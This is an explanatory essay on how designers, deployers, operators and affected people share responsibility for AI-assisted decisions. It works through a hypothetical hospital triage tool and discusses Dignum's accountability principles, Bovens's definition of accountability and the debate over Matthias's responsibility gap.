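# Responsibility with humans in the loop: how designers, operators and affected people share accountability for AI decisions

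## The people around an AI decision and what it means to hold them responsible

Courts, public agencies and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to score, sort and recommend, and often a person decides how to use the output. Judges in several American states consult computed risk scores when deciding sentences and parole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) recounts a 2016 investigation which showed that judges did not fully understand how the software arrived at the scores. When such a decision does harm, many people have had a part in it, from the programmers to whoever acted on the output. Writers on the subject ask what each of these people owes beforehand and what others may fairly demand of them afterwards. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, among others, argues that even when a machine meets ethical standards,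 the people around it must still meet their own.

### The triage case

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a triage tool on the records of past emergency patients. The tool uses a new patient's symptoms and vital signs to rate how urgently that person needs a doctor. A hospital board buys it and rules that a rating takes effect only after a nurse confirms it. One evening the tool rates a patient as low priority, the nurse on duty confirms the rating, and the patient dies while waiting.

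The company is the *designer*, a term that also covers the supplier of any underlying model. The hospital is the *deployer*, because its board decided to use the tool and set the conditions of its use. The nurse is the *operator*, who reviews the output and accepts or overrides it. The patient is an *affected person*, as are the relatives who bear the consequences.

Accidents that are hard to blame on one person happened before machine learning. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, and they concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic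 error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

The word "user" could mean almost any of the parties, so a rule that "the user is responsible for checking the output" does little to assign responsibility unless it specifies which user. For a software company, the user is often the customer who accepts the contract. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of AI coding tools, for example, uses the word for the party that the European Union's AI Act calls the deployer. On a hospital ward, the user is the nurse at the screen. At home, it is the private customer who asks a chatbot about chest pain, and who is then both operator and affected person. British hospitals also call their patients "service users".

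### Where the person stands in the loop

People who work on automation classify systems by what a person can do and when. With a *human in the loop*, the system's decision takes effect only after a person authorises it. The hospital's system works this way, since a rating has no effect until the nurse confirms it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In the hospital, the ratings would reorder the queue at once, and a nurse watching the screen could move someone up. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can step in before the decision takes effect. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driver-assistance systems that override the driver because human reactions are too slow to avoid a collision.

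Each of these arrangements has drawbacks. Approval at each step slows the work down, and the person approving may know too little to add anything. A supervisor on the loop has to keep track of both the system and its surroundings, and one who trusts the system too much will rarely step in. People out of the loop lose the skill they would need to take over when the system fails. They still decide where to use the system and how to evaluate it. European guidelines call this having a human "in command".

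People use "human in the loop" in different ways, and the difference matters to someone in the nurse's position. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", as quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Being able to intervene is a weaker condition than having to authorise, so under this definition a hospital could let ratings take effect whenever the nurse stayed silent and still report a human in the loop. No arrangement guarantees that the person contributes much. Methnani and colleagues insist that presence alone does not amount to meaningful human control, which has conditions of its own.

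### "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O"

Saying that the nurse is responsible for the death can mean several things, some true and others false of the same nurse. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) analyses such statements using the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The paper adapts four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: being a cause, having a role with duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible.

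We need to specify the occurrence, or what someone is responsible for, just as carefully. Porter and colleagues distinguish the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions from those of an AI system, which they mark with an asterisk, and they treat consequences separately. The tool's rating is a decision*, the nurse's confirmation is a human decision, and the death is a consequence. If the board never tried the tool on its own patients, that is an omission. Someone can be fully responsible for the confirmation and only partly, or not at all, for the death.

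Suppose the nurse has several minutes and the patient's full notes, which mention chest pain, and she confirms the low rating to keep the queue moving. Now suppose instead that she has a few seconds and a screen showing only a coloured label.

Both nurses are causes of the death. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory that defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Here the set includes the illness, the low rating, the board's rule that confirmed ratings fix the order of treatment, and the confirmation. Without the confirmation, the other conditions would not suffice, because an unconfirmed rating has no effect. By the same reasoning, the designer and the board are also causes, and the test does not rank them. But if the illness would have killed the patient however quickly a doctor came, each nurse caused only a delay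 in treatment.

Saying that someone caused an outcome in this sense does not mean they are to blame. Even so, NHS England guidance advises hospital investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, since being a cause is necessary for moral responsibility but never enough for it.

**Forward-looking responsibility** is a duty, usually attached to a role, to see that something goes well or that a harm is prevented. The nurse has a duty to catch bad ratings, while the tool can have tasks but not duties. Porter and colleagues say such duties should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. They give the example of a carmaker that expects a driver to take over instantly from an automated vehicle, which is unrealistic.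 The nurse is in much the same position, because she has only seconds and a coloured label to help her carry out the duty she has on paper. Whoever gave her that duty should have to justify assigning it.

The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote about the institutions of the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a professional association or a journalist. The actor has to explain and defend what he or she did. The forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and a bad judgement can have consequences ranging from fines to a ruined reputation. The actor is accountable even if no consequences follow, as long as they were possible.

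The definition is deliberately narrow. A hospital that publishes its tool's error rates has been transparent, but it has not yet accounted to anyone, because no particular forum is questioning it. A hospital that consults patients before buying the tool has let them participate, but accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at conduct. Relatives who demand an explanation are trying to make themselves a forum. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a 2026 paper that applies the model to people who contest AI decisions, lists compliance, a negotiated partial change, deflection and refusal as responses they may receive.

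Both nurses are accountable, so a ward manager may ask either of them why she confirmed the rating. The nurse with the coloured label has a good answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the demand for reasons comes before any blame, and that someone who can justify or excuse what she did should not then be blamed. The records may not support her answer, though. Farrag and Saber observe that an approval in a software project records that someone with authority performed an act, but not what that person understood. Similarly, a hospital log entry of "confirmed" would look the same whether the nurse had read the notes or never seen them.

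**Liability.** A legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty can arise without moral fault. In common-law countries, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person doing the same job, so a newcomer can fall short even if she does her best. If the nurse was negligent, the hospital may have to pay compensation as her employer, however careful its board was. Criminal liability usually requires intention, recklessness or knowledge.

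### Control and knowledge

A person is blameworthy if it is fitting to blame her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require that she had adequate control over what she did and was aware of what mattered about it. On one standard reading, control means that she could have done otherwise. Porter and colleagues also require that she fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally expect from one another.

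Abegail lacks control when someone pushes her and she lands on a bystander's foot. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) contrasts her with Babila, who steps on the same foot because she wants to hurt its owner. The pain is the same in both cases, but only Babila deserves disapproval. John lacks knowledge when he presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm.

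Ignorance is not always an excuse. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds an aircraft's control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. If she is to blame for not knowing, she is to blame for the take-off. A nurse who skipped a training session on the tool's known weaknesses would be in the pilot's position, but not a nurse who was never offered the session.

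Philosophers disagree about how far back such reasoning may go. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy hold that blame must trace back to a moment when the person consciously believed she was doing wrong and did it anyway. Such moments are rare or hard to identify, so these philosophers accept that much ordinary blame is unwarranted, or at least too uncertain to rely on. Their opponents point to a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food. Most people would blame the babysitter, even though the babysitter never thought of the danger. An operator who confirms one rating after another likewise stops thinking consciously about each, and on Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy's view that habit alone could excuse her.

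On less strict views, the nurse with the notes is more responsible, because she had time to refuse and could see the reason to. The nurse with the label could perhaps have refused too, but she had no information suggesting that she should. Porter and colleagues add that responsibility will often be a matter of degree, with the person nearest the harm bearing only part of the fault.

### Whether the system itself can be to blame

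The tool produced the rating, and ordinary people do blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read about AI failures based on publicised cases. They judged the AI to be more in the wrong when the failure involved a moral violation, but not the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

Most philosophers hold that current AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues argue that these systems do not act voluntarily because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Others cite a lack of consciousness, understanding or the capacity to suffer punishment. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and own it. This requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer with a wrong reading is malfunctioning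 rather than mistaken, because temperature means nothing to it. A language model computes probabilities for possible next pieces of text and samples one, and the randomness of the draw does not make the result a choice. Responsibility therefore stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

Keshet's account of training leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers do train models on their own sampled outputs. This omission hardly affects the conclusion, which depends on the premise that meaning for the system itself is both required and absent. A critic who rejects either part of that premise will not be persuaded. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) avoids the question of what goes on inside the machine. It argues that if the purpose of holding anyone to account is to maintain or improve society, only humans should count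 as moral agents.

The dissenters differ in how much they claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a computer that could reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible, though he knew of no such computer. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could act for moral reasons without being conscious. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 to treat artificial agents as accountable but not responsible, somewhat as people treat dogs. People could then correct or delete an agent without settling which human was at fault. Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from the humans who build and deploy the agents.

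Altehenger and colleagues go further and argue that some existing or near-future AI systems can be blameworthy in one established sense. To blame an agent in this sense is to judge it badly and disapprove of what it did, and such blame is fitting whenever the agent's conduct expresses a lack of good will. They start with a human taxi driver who runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would take time, and argue that an AI system's conduct can show comparable indifference. Altehenger and Menges had earlier argued in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024) that blaming AI systems can serve a purpose whether or not they are blameworthy, but they limited this claim to systems that represent the world, have goals and act on them.

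A triage tool that turns vital signs into a rating barely meets that description. Altehenger and colleagues grant that even a system that fully met it could be blameworthy in their sense without deserving punishment or being obliged to justify its conduct. The patient's relatives could be right to call the tool callous and still have to ask the hospital or the company for an explanation.

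## Dignum's case for demanding as much of people as of the machine

In *Responsible Autonomy*, a 2017 paper from Delft University of Technology, Virginia Dignum still left room for a machine to give such an explanation itself. The paper is about how engineers could build systems that weigh moral considerations when they decide. Its examples include a medicine dispenser with too little of a drug for two patients and a rescue robot that must choose which victim to reach first. A triage tool would be a similar example. Dignum is now professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, and her focus has shifted from the ethics built into the machine to the conduct of the people who build, buy and use it.

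### Three principles and a chain

Computer scientists often describe AI systems as autonomous, interactive and adaptable, meaning that they act without direct control, respond to their surroundings and change with experience. Dignum adds three principles that their design should satisfy: accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART).

Dignum first defines accountability as the ability to derive a decision from the algorithms and data behind it. She thinks this requires the system to contain some representation of the moral values and social norms that hold where it works. Responsibility requires a clear chain from the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else whose actions contributed to it. Transparency means people can inspect the algorithms and the data, including where the data came from and how they change.

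In the triage case, an investigator should be able to work out from the recorded pulse and symptoms why the tool gave a low rating. She should also be able to find out who chose the training records, who sold the tool, who bought it and who confirmed the rating, and to see, for instance, that the training records came from a hospital that treated few elderly patients.

The chain of responsibility has to be clear even when the machine directly causes the harm. Dignum makes a similar point about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an observer pulls a lever to divert it towards one. Dignum argues that whoever operates the lever, human or machine, is not solely responsible, because social, legal and physical infrastructure also helps to determine the decision. The nurse is in the observer's position, which the board helped to create when it ruled that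 her confirmation would fix the patient's place in the queue.

### Four ways to settle a moral decision

Dignum then asks who or what should make the decision, and gives four options. The first is human control, where a person decides or supervises a system that does. This includes people both in and on the loop, and ranges from an autopilot supervised by a pilot to a "guardian angel" system that monitors the pilot. The second is regulation, where the surroundings are arranged so that the machine never faces the dilemma, as on a smart highway where the road infrastructure controls the cars. The third is an artificial moral agent, a system that reasons about right and wrong and can explain its behaviour in those terms. The fourth is to leave the decision to chance, on the argument that if both courses of action are wrong, it may be better not to choose deliberately.

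Dignum's own table shows where the three principles fall under the first three options. The last row below comes from her text, and the hospital examples are added for illustration.

| What settles the decision | Example in a hospital | Accountability | Responsibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A nurse confirms or rejects each rating | Delegated to user | Delegated to user | Delegated to user |
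| Regulation | A fixed rule sends every patient with chest pain straight to a doctor | Institution | Institution | System, by requirement |
| Artificial moral agent | The tool weighs the patients' claims and gives its reasons | System, by explanation | System, by deliberation | System, by requirement |
| Chance | The system draws lots between equally urgent patients | Not possible | Not possible | Not stated |

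The entry for human control matters most to the nurse because it assigns her all three principles. Transparency is the strangest of them to delegate, since she cannot inspect a model she did not build or trace the records it learned from.

In the same row, however, Dignum lists what the system must do for its user: reason in real time, keep the user aware of the situation, explain itself and show its internal state in a form the user can understand. One can fairly read the delegation as depending on these conditions. A nurse who gets a few seconds and a coloured label, instead of the notes, several minutes and an explanation of the rating, has been given responsibility without the means to exercise it. Dignum does not say who is responsible when the means are missing. The obvious answer is that responsibility returns to whoever delegated it, which here means the company for the missing explanation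 and the hospital for the missing time. But a hospital that took only the words "delegated to user" from the table could use them to justify leaving everything to the nurse.

### Responsible but not accountable

The paper is inconsistent about artificial moral agents. In the text, Dignum writes that the algorithmic approach can be described as responsible but not accountable, because machine-learning algorithms may be unable to explain a decision, but one can still point to the machine as its cause. She contrasts this with company chiefs who have claimed to be accountable for business decisions but not responsible for fraud. In the table, however, the artificial moral agent is accountable "by explanation".

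Part of the conflict goes away if the text describes the opaque learning systems of the time and the table describes an agent that no one has built yet. Under Dignum's definition, an artificial moral agent must be able to explain itself, so a system that cannot does not qualify.

That repair is incomplete, because the paper uses both "accountability" and "responsibility" in two senses. Accountability first means that a decision can be derived from algorithms and data, which is a property software can have. Later Dignum connects it with answerability, blameworthiness and liability. Explaining a rating, however well, does not make a triage tool liable for a death. Responsibility first means a chain that leads to people, and later means being in charge of something or being the cause of its success or failure. The tool is one of the causes of the death, but that does not settle who should answer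 for it.

Dignum revised the definitions within months. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article from September 2017, she defines accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions to the people a system deals with. She still uses "responsibility" for both people and machines. It now refers to "the role of people themselves" and to the ability of AI systems to answer for a decision and identify errors. She even writes that no system can be truly intelligent if it cannot understand responsibility.

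Her 2021 paper with Leila Methnani, Andrea Aler Tubella and Andreas Theodorou largely separates the two. Methnani and colleagues treat responsibility as forward-looking and accountability as backward-looking. They say that the organisations and individuals who benefit from developing, deploying and using systems can be held accountable, but not the systems themselves. A tool's explanation is then evidence people use when they answer for a decision. Methnani and colleagues keep some of the older usage, however, by counting a system's ability to reason within a moral framework as a technical side of responsibility.

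Methnani and colleagues add that what people must justify depends on which of Bovens's forums they answer to. After the patient's death, the nurse might have to answer to her professional body and the hospital to a court, and they would face different questions.

A dispute over Apple's credit card shows what happens when the people who must answer for a decision lack information about how it was made. The card used a lending algorithm supplied by the bank Goldman Sachs, and some men received much higher limits than their wives, even where the wife had the better credit score. Customers who complained were told only that an algorithm had decided. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that Apple took on a role when it launched the card but could not fulfil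 it, because its staff could not see how the bank's system worked. They want every such role defined before launch, and the people in it given the information they need, as part of a design that lets people change how independently a system acts.

### From the machine's ethics to people's choices

In her 2019 book, also called *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum already wrote that responsible AI is not about the characteristics of AI systems "but about our own role", as quoted in a review by Yorke-Smith (2020), a colleague from Delft. He takes the book's central point to be that people should design, develop and deploy AI responsibly, and asks who would disagree with that.

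In her 2022 keynote, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence – from Principles to Practice*, Dignum says responsible AI requires "more responsibility and more accountability" from the people and organisations involved, both for what the systems do and for their own decision to use AI in a given setting. She rejects the idea that it gives machines some responsibility and so relieves people of theirs. She calls this part of the talk "question zero".

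The hospital's board must also be able to explain why it wanted computed ratings, even if the tool performs exactly as the company promised and the nurse reads every file carefully. If patients were waiting because the hospital had too few doctors, a tool that reorders the queue would not shorten it.

In *Virginia Dignum on Engineers, Values and Giving the Public A Voice* (2022), an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Dignum describes how easily people hide behind the words "sorry, the system says so". She adds that if experts cannot understand why a system suggests a particular diagnosis, they should think hard about whether to use it.

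Dignum writes in the keynote that AI systems, being fundamentally tools, are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users", which fits badly with the rest of the keynote. Both 2017 papers contain nearly the same words. Taken literally, the claim leaves out the responsibility of manufacturers and developers, and it is untrue of a nurse who can confirm or reject a rating but cannot change how the tool works. Dignum immediately qualifies it, saying that a system's potential autonomy and capacity to learn call for explicit attention to accountability, responsibility and transparency in design. The claim makes sense as a denial that the machine is in charge, but it doesn't help people decide how to divide responsibility among themselves.

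Dignum's blog post "The AI Paradox" (2026) introduces her book of the same name, published in February 2026. In the post, she argues that the more decisions people delegate to machines, the more they depend on human judgement. AI systems cannot be responsible for consequences, she writes, whereas humans can and must be. She considers superintelligent machines a less urgent threat than people who abdicate responsibility by treating AI as an autonomous decision-maker. In 2017 she had allowed that an artificial moral agent might itself carry accountability and responsibility, but she no longer does so in the post.

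TVN24 (2026), in *Zajmuje się etyką sztucznej inteligencji*, reported in August that someone had filed a complaint about the book with Sweden's research-misconduct board. The complaint said that six of the book's references lead to sources that do not exist, and alleged that AI invented them. Dignum replied that software had converted the references wrongly and that she had used chatbots only to polish her English. The board was still examining the case. Her argument about responsibility does not depend on the outcome, since she had published its main steps by 2022.

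In interviews this year she has addressed a wider range of people. Realtid's *Hon leder en av Sveriges största AI-satsningar* (2026) reports her warning that companies and public bodies adopt AI because others do, without asking why they need it or who is responsible when it fails. On a Carnegie Council podcast in July, she objected to people talking about AI as if it were weather, where they can only decide whether to take an umbrella. She said that people build AI and could choose not to, and that a very small group usually makes that choice. Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026) quotes her on some of the choices involved: what data to collect, whose interests come first, what to optimise and which trade-offs to accept.

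In *Especialista em IA alerta*, an interview for the Portuguese broadcaster Renascença (Espírito Santo, 2026), Dignum faults governments for lacking the courage to restrain large technology companies, and users for letting the fear of missing out stop them from asking how their AI is made. She compares these users to people who buy eggs but would rather not know how the hens live, and she wants them to demand better AI.

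That may be reasonable advice for someone choosing a chatbot at home, but a patient in an emergency department can't choose a different triage tool and may not know that the hospital uses one. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) describes a growing view that institutions, not individual users, have primary responsibility for governance, oversight and deciding when not to use AI. Dignum's own remark about the very small group supports this view, because if few people make the important choices, they should bear most of the responsibility for them.

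### The argument in steps

This section reconstructs the case Dignum makes across several works. The word "comparable" comes from the reconstruction and is not a quotation from her.

1. AI systems are artefacts that people make for human purposes.
2. The standards asked of an AI system are standards for the whole arrangement of people and machines in which it works.
3. People are parts of that arrangement.
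4. Therefore, people must meet standards comparable to those asked of the machine.

The first premise is close to Dignum's own wording. In lecture slides titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, she calls AI systems "artefacts built by us for our own purposes". Even when a system learns, somebody chose to train it on certain records and for a certain job, though nobody chooses everything it does.

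For the second premise, Dignum argues in the keynote that guidelines should address the "socio-technical ecosystem", meaning the technology together with the people and institutions around it. Suppose two hospitals use the same triage tool, but only in the first does a doctor recheck every patient the tool rates as low priority after half an hour. The tool may be safe enough in the first hospital and dangerous in the second. The premise does not hold for every standard, since software that crashes is faulty wherever it runs. It is much more plausible for safety, fairness and accountability, which depend on what people do with the output.

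The third premise is uncontroversial, but the conclusion does not follow from the three premises as they stand, because what is true of a whole need not be true of each part. For example, a hospital must staff its emergency department around the clock, but this does not mean that each nurse must work around the clock.

Dignum also says in the keynote that the "social component" of the ecosystem is the part that can and should take responsibility, so that society can trust the whole. If machines cannot take responsibility, people must meet whatever the standards require in that respect. This supports a more modest conclusion, that the people involved must together ensure that the whole meets its standards, and that each of them is responsible for part of that work. It does not show that every person must meet every standard alone.

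Dignum comes closest to saying that people and machines should carry equal burdens in the journal article of September 2017, where she writes that "greater autonomy must come with greater responsibility". She does not say it there, because she is describing how demands should grow as systems act more independently, and she adds in the same sentence that autonomy and responsibility necessarily differ between machines and people.

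### What "comparable" could mean

"Comparable" might mean that people must meet the same standards as the machine, that they bear the same amount of responsibility, or that they bear the same kind. The outcome for the nurse depends on which meaning is used.

Suppose the hospital refuses to buy any tool that cannot give reasons for its ratings. If it applies the same standard to people, it must also ask the nurse why she confirmed a rating and the board why it bought the tool. The nurse who had the notes can say that she saw the chest pain and wanted to keep the queue moving. This is a poor reason, but others can examine it and judge her by it. The nurse who had only the label can say only that the tool rated the patient low. Her confirmation fails the test that the hospital applies to its software because the board gave her nothing to reason with, so to apply the standard consistently, the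 hospital must then question the board.

The nurse and the tool don't have to give their reasons in the same form. The tool might list weighted factors, while the nurse writes a line in the file. Not every standard for the tool applies to the nurse, either. A hospital may require a tool to rate a patient within a second because computers can do that, but it has no reason to require the same of a nurse.

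Demanding the same amount of responsibility from the nurse as from the machine is harder to defend. On Dignum's later view the machine has no responsibility, so the nurse would have none either, which is the opposite of what Dignum wants. Measuring responsibility by causal contribution does not help, since the two nurses contributed equally even though one had minutes and the other seconds. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways such arrangements fail, concludes that the failures are often outside the person's control and warns against scapegoating that person.

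When Dignum asks for "more responsibility", she means that AI does not relieve people of any, not that a nurse should be compared with a tool. The board must answer for an additional decision, but that alone does not add to what the nurse must answer for.

Concentrating accountability on one person can also do harm. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) cite the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who found that people who know they may have to explain their actions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. A nurse who expects to be blamed for every wrong confirmation could protect herself by rejecting all low urgency ratings. Every patient would then be treated as urgent, so the sickest would wait longer.

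If the tool had the same kind of responsibility as the nurse, it would be answerable in the same sense. The June 2017 table gives this some support, because it assigns accountability to a system that can explain itself. Dignum's later work does not support it, and the 2021 paper rules it out. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, report that many scholars share Deborah Johnson's worry about drawing responsibility away from the people behind the system. The hospital could tell the relatives that the tool was partly at fault, but they could not discipline it or collect compensation from it.

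The argument therefore supports only one of the three, the same standards, and supports it only for the people as a group. Each person's obligations depend on their role and the means that come with it.

### Speed, consistency and a duty on everyone

Many AI systems exist because people are slow and inconsistent. A tool can give the same symptoms the same rating at four in the morning as at noon, but a tired nurse may not. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so it seems unreasonable to hold the nurse to standards that engineers set for a machine.

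Dignum can reply that her standards apply to the whole arrangement of people and tool, so the nurse does not have to match the tool. If the tool produces sixty ratings an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, one nurse can check twelve of them. The hospital can add nurses, send only doubtful ratings for review, stop describing the nurse's click as a check, or decide against the tool. When a system has to act without waiting for a person, as some driver-assistance systems do, the people who designed and approved it have to meet the standards before anyone uses it.

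This reply could lead a hospital to turn down a tool that nobody can properly check but that might still make fewer fatal mistakes than nurses working alone. The hospital would then lose patients it could have saved. To answer Dignum's question zero, the board must weigh those deaths too. It need not refuse whenever oversight is imperfect, and it would have to justify a refusal as carefully as a purchase.

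A different worry is that Dignum asks something of so many people that nobody in particular has to act. Her lecture slides end with "we all are responsible", and the chain of responsibility they describe includes researchers and governments. In the 2021 paper, Methnani and colleagues extend it to anyone who influences the relevant technologies and policies or is influenced by them, which would include the patient. Yorke-Smith asks who will identify with their share of the responsibility, and notes that the 2019 book does not detail how people should act in practice. A related difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, is holding anyone responsible for what many people did together.

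The best reply separates doing the work from being accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren describe a chart that managers use to list who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people may be responsible for carrying it out, but exactly one person, who has the authority to say yes or no, is accountable. For the triage tool, the hospital could name a medical director as accountable for the decision to use it and for the time allowed for each check. Nurses would share the work of reviewing ratings, and a named manager at the company would be accountable for the error rates it publishes.

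Cranefield and Oren also describe rules that the computer scientist Matteo Baldoni and his colleagues proposed for organisations of software agents. Under these rules, an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it may state what resources it needs before accepting one. Nurses could use the same right. If a nurse says she needs the notes and three minutes per patient, and gets neither, she has put on record why she should not answer for the result.

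Methnani and colleagues make a compatible demand, that roles be settled before a system goes into use. A universal duty can therefore bind particular people, provided that someone has the authority to divide it among them and enforce the division. Inside the hospital, the board has that authority. But the board cannot give the company orders, and no manager oversees both, so a contract or the law has to divide the duty between designer and deployer.

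## Whether anyone can be blamed when a learning system errs

Dividing duties in advance does not settle whom to blame if everyone carries theirs out and the patient dies anyway. Suppose the company tested its triage tool on a wide range of patients, the board tried it out before buying it, and the nurse read the full notes and found nothing alarming. The tool still rated the patient as low priority, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that when machines learn, it can be unjust to blame anyone for such an error. Philosophers still disagree about whether the gap exists.

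### Matthias's argument

The manual of an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do in normal use. In Matthias's view, by specifying this, the manufacturer transfers control, and therefore responsibility, to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

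Sometimes neither is at fault. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost. Matthias accepts this outcome. His worry is that learning machines will produce more and more cases in which nobody had enough control. His argument runs roughly as follows:

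1. It is just to blame someone for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose otherwise.
2. What a learning system does depends partly on what it has picked up from examples and from its surroundings, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict or prevent its particular errors.
3. Therefore, it is unjust to blame any of them for those errors.
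4. Society will not give up such systems, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.
5. Therefore, society faces a growing class of harms for which it has nobody to blame.

The first premise combines the two usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge. Most of the paper defends the second premise by describing how programmers gradually lose control. The programmer of a conventional system writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its trainer can only feed it test cases and look at the output. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often while it is already at work. Tests then go out of date as the system changes, and its designer has to allow errors because the system learns from them. In genetic programming, a process modelled on evolution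 writes the program.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. In another, an imagined version of Sony's robot dog AIBO discovers that it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on.

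The triage tool fits this description only in part. If the company froze the tool before delivery, it doesn't change on the ward, and the hospital can measure how often it errs. But nobody can predict which patients it will get wrong. Matthias does not think error rates are enough. He writes in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility.

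He also rejects having a human expert check the output and take responsibility for it. One of his examples is a system that detects lung cancer in microscope images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If every machine could have its own expert, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This argument doesn't settle the case of the triage tool, because a hospital may want both a tool and a nurse.

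In another footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer who fails to advertise a lift's dangers might be responsible for selling it. He treats this as a separate matter, but several of his critics think the responsibility lies in such decisions.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, and they have less control over its choices the more autonomous it is. The commanding officer sent it into battle, but her orders did not determine whom it would attack. Nobody can punish the weapon itself, because it cannot suffer.

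Sparrow adds the moral premise that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each wrongful death. He concludes that using these weapons is wrong, whereas Matthias expects society to keep its learning machines and find another way to deal with the gap.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to bear full responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses a similar case to support the opposite conclusion. An officer gives a child a weapon, and the child kills civilians. Most people would hold the officer responsible, because he knew this could happen and that he would be unable to stop it.

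### Foreseeing the kind of error

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that blame requires control over events once they are under way, and so rejects the first premise of the argument as Matthias and Sparrow understand it. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew about the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, someone who sends out an autonomous weapon does not know whom it will hit, but does know that it may kill civilians. The chapter allows for a gap in responsibility only if the harm was unforeseeable or some other condition of responsibility is missing.

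But this kind of foresight is not enough for blame. A careful driver knows that cars kill cyclists and drives anyway, yet few people would blame her if a cyclist swerved in front of her and she could not stop in time. The driver with epilepsy is to blame if the risk she took was unreasonable, for example because her doctor had told her not to drive.

In ordinary morality and in law, a person who takes an unreasonable risk is reckless if she knows about it and negligent if she doesn't but should. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that familiar ideas like these deal with most of the supposed gaps in responsibility. A board that buys a triage tool knowing that nobody has tested it on elderly patients is reckless, and one that never asks is negligent. If the board asks, runs a trial and takes every reasonable precaution, a death caused by the tool's error is an accident,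 and people do not normally insist that someone is to blame for every accident.

Matthias's footnote about statistics doesn't defeat this reply. Someone who fires into a crowd is to blame for firing, even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. Similarly, the board can be to blame even though it couldn't tell from an error rate which patient would die, and so did not choose that patient's death.

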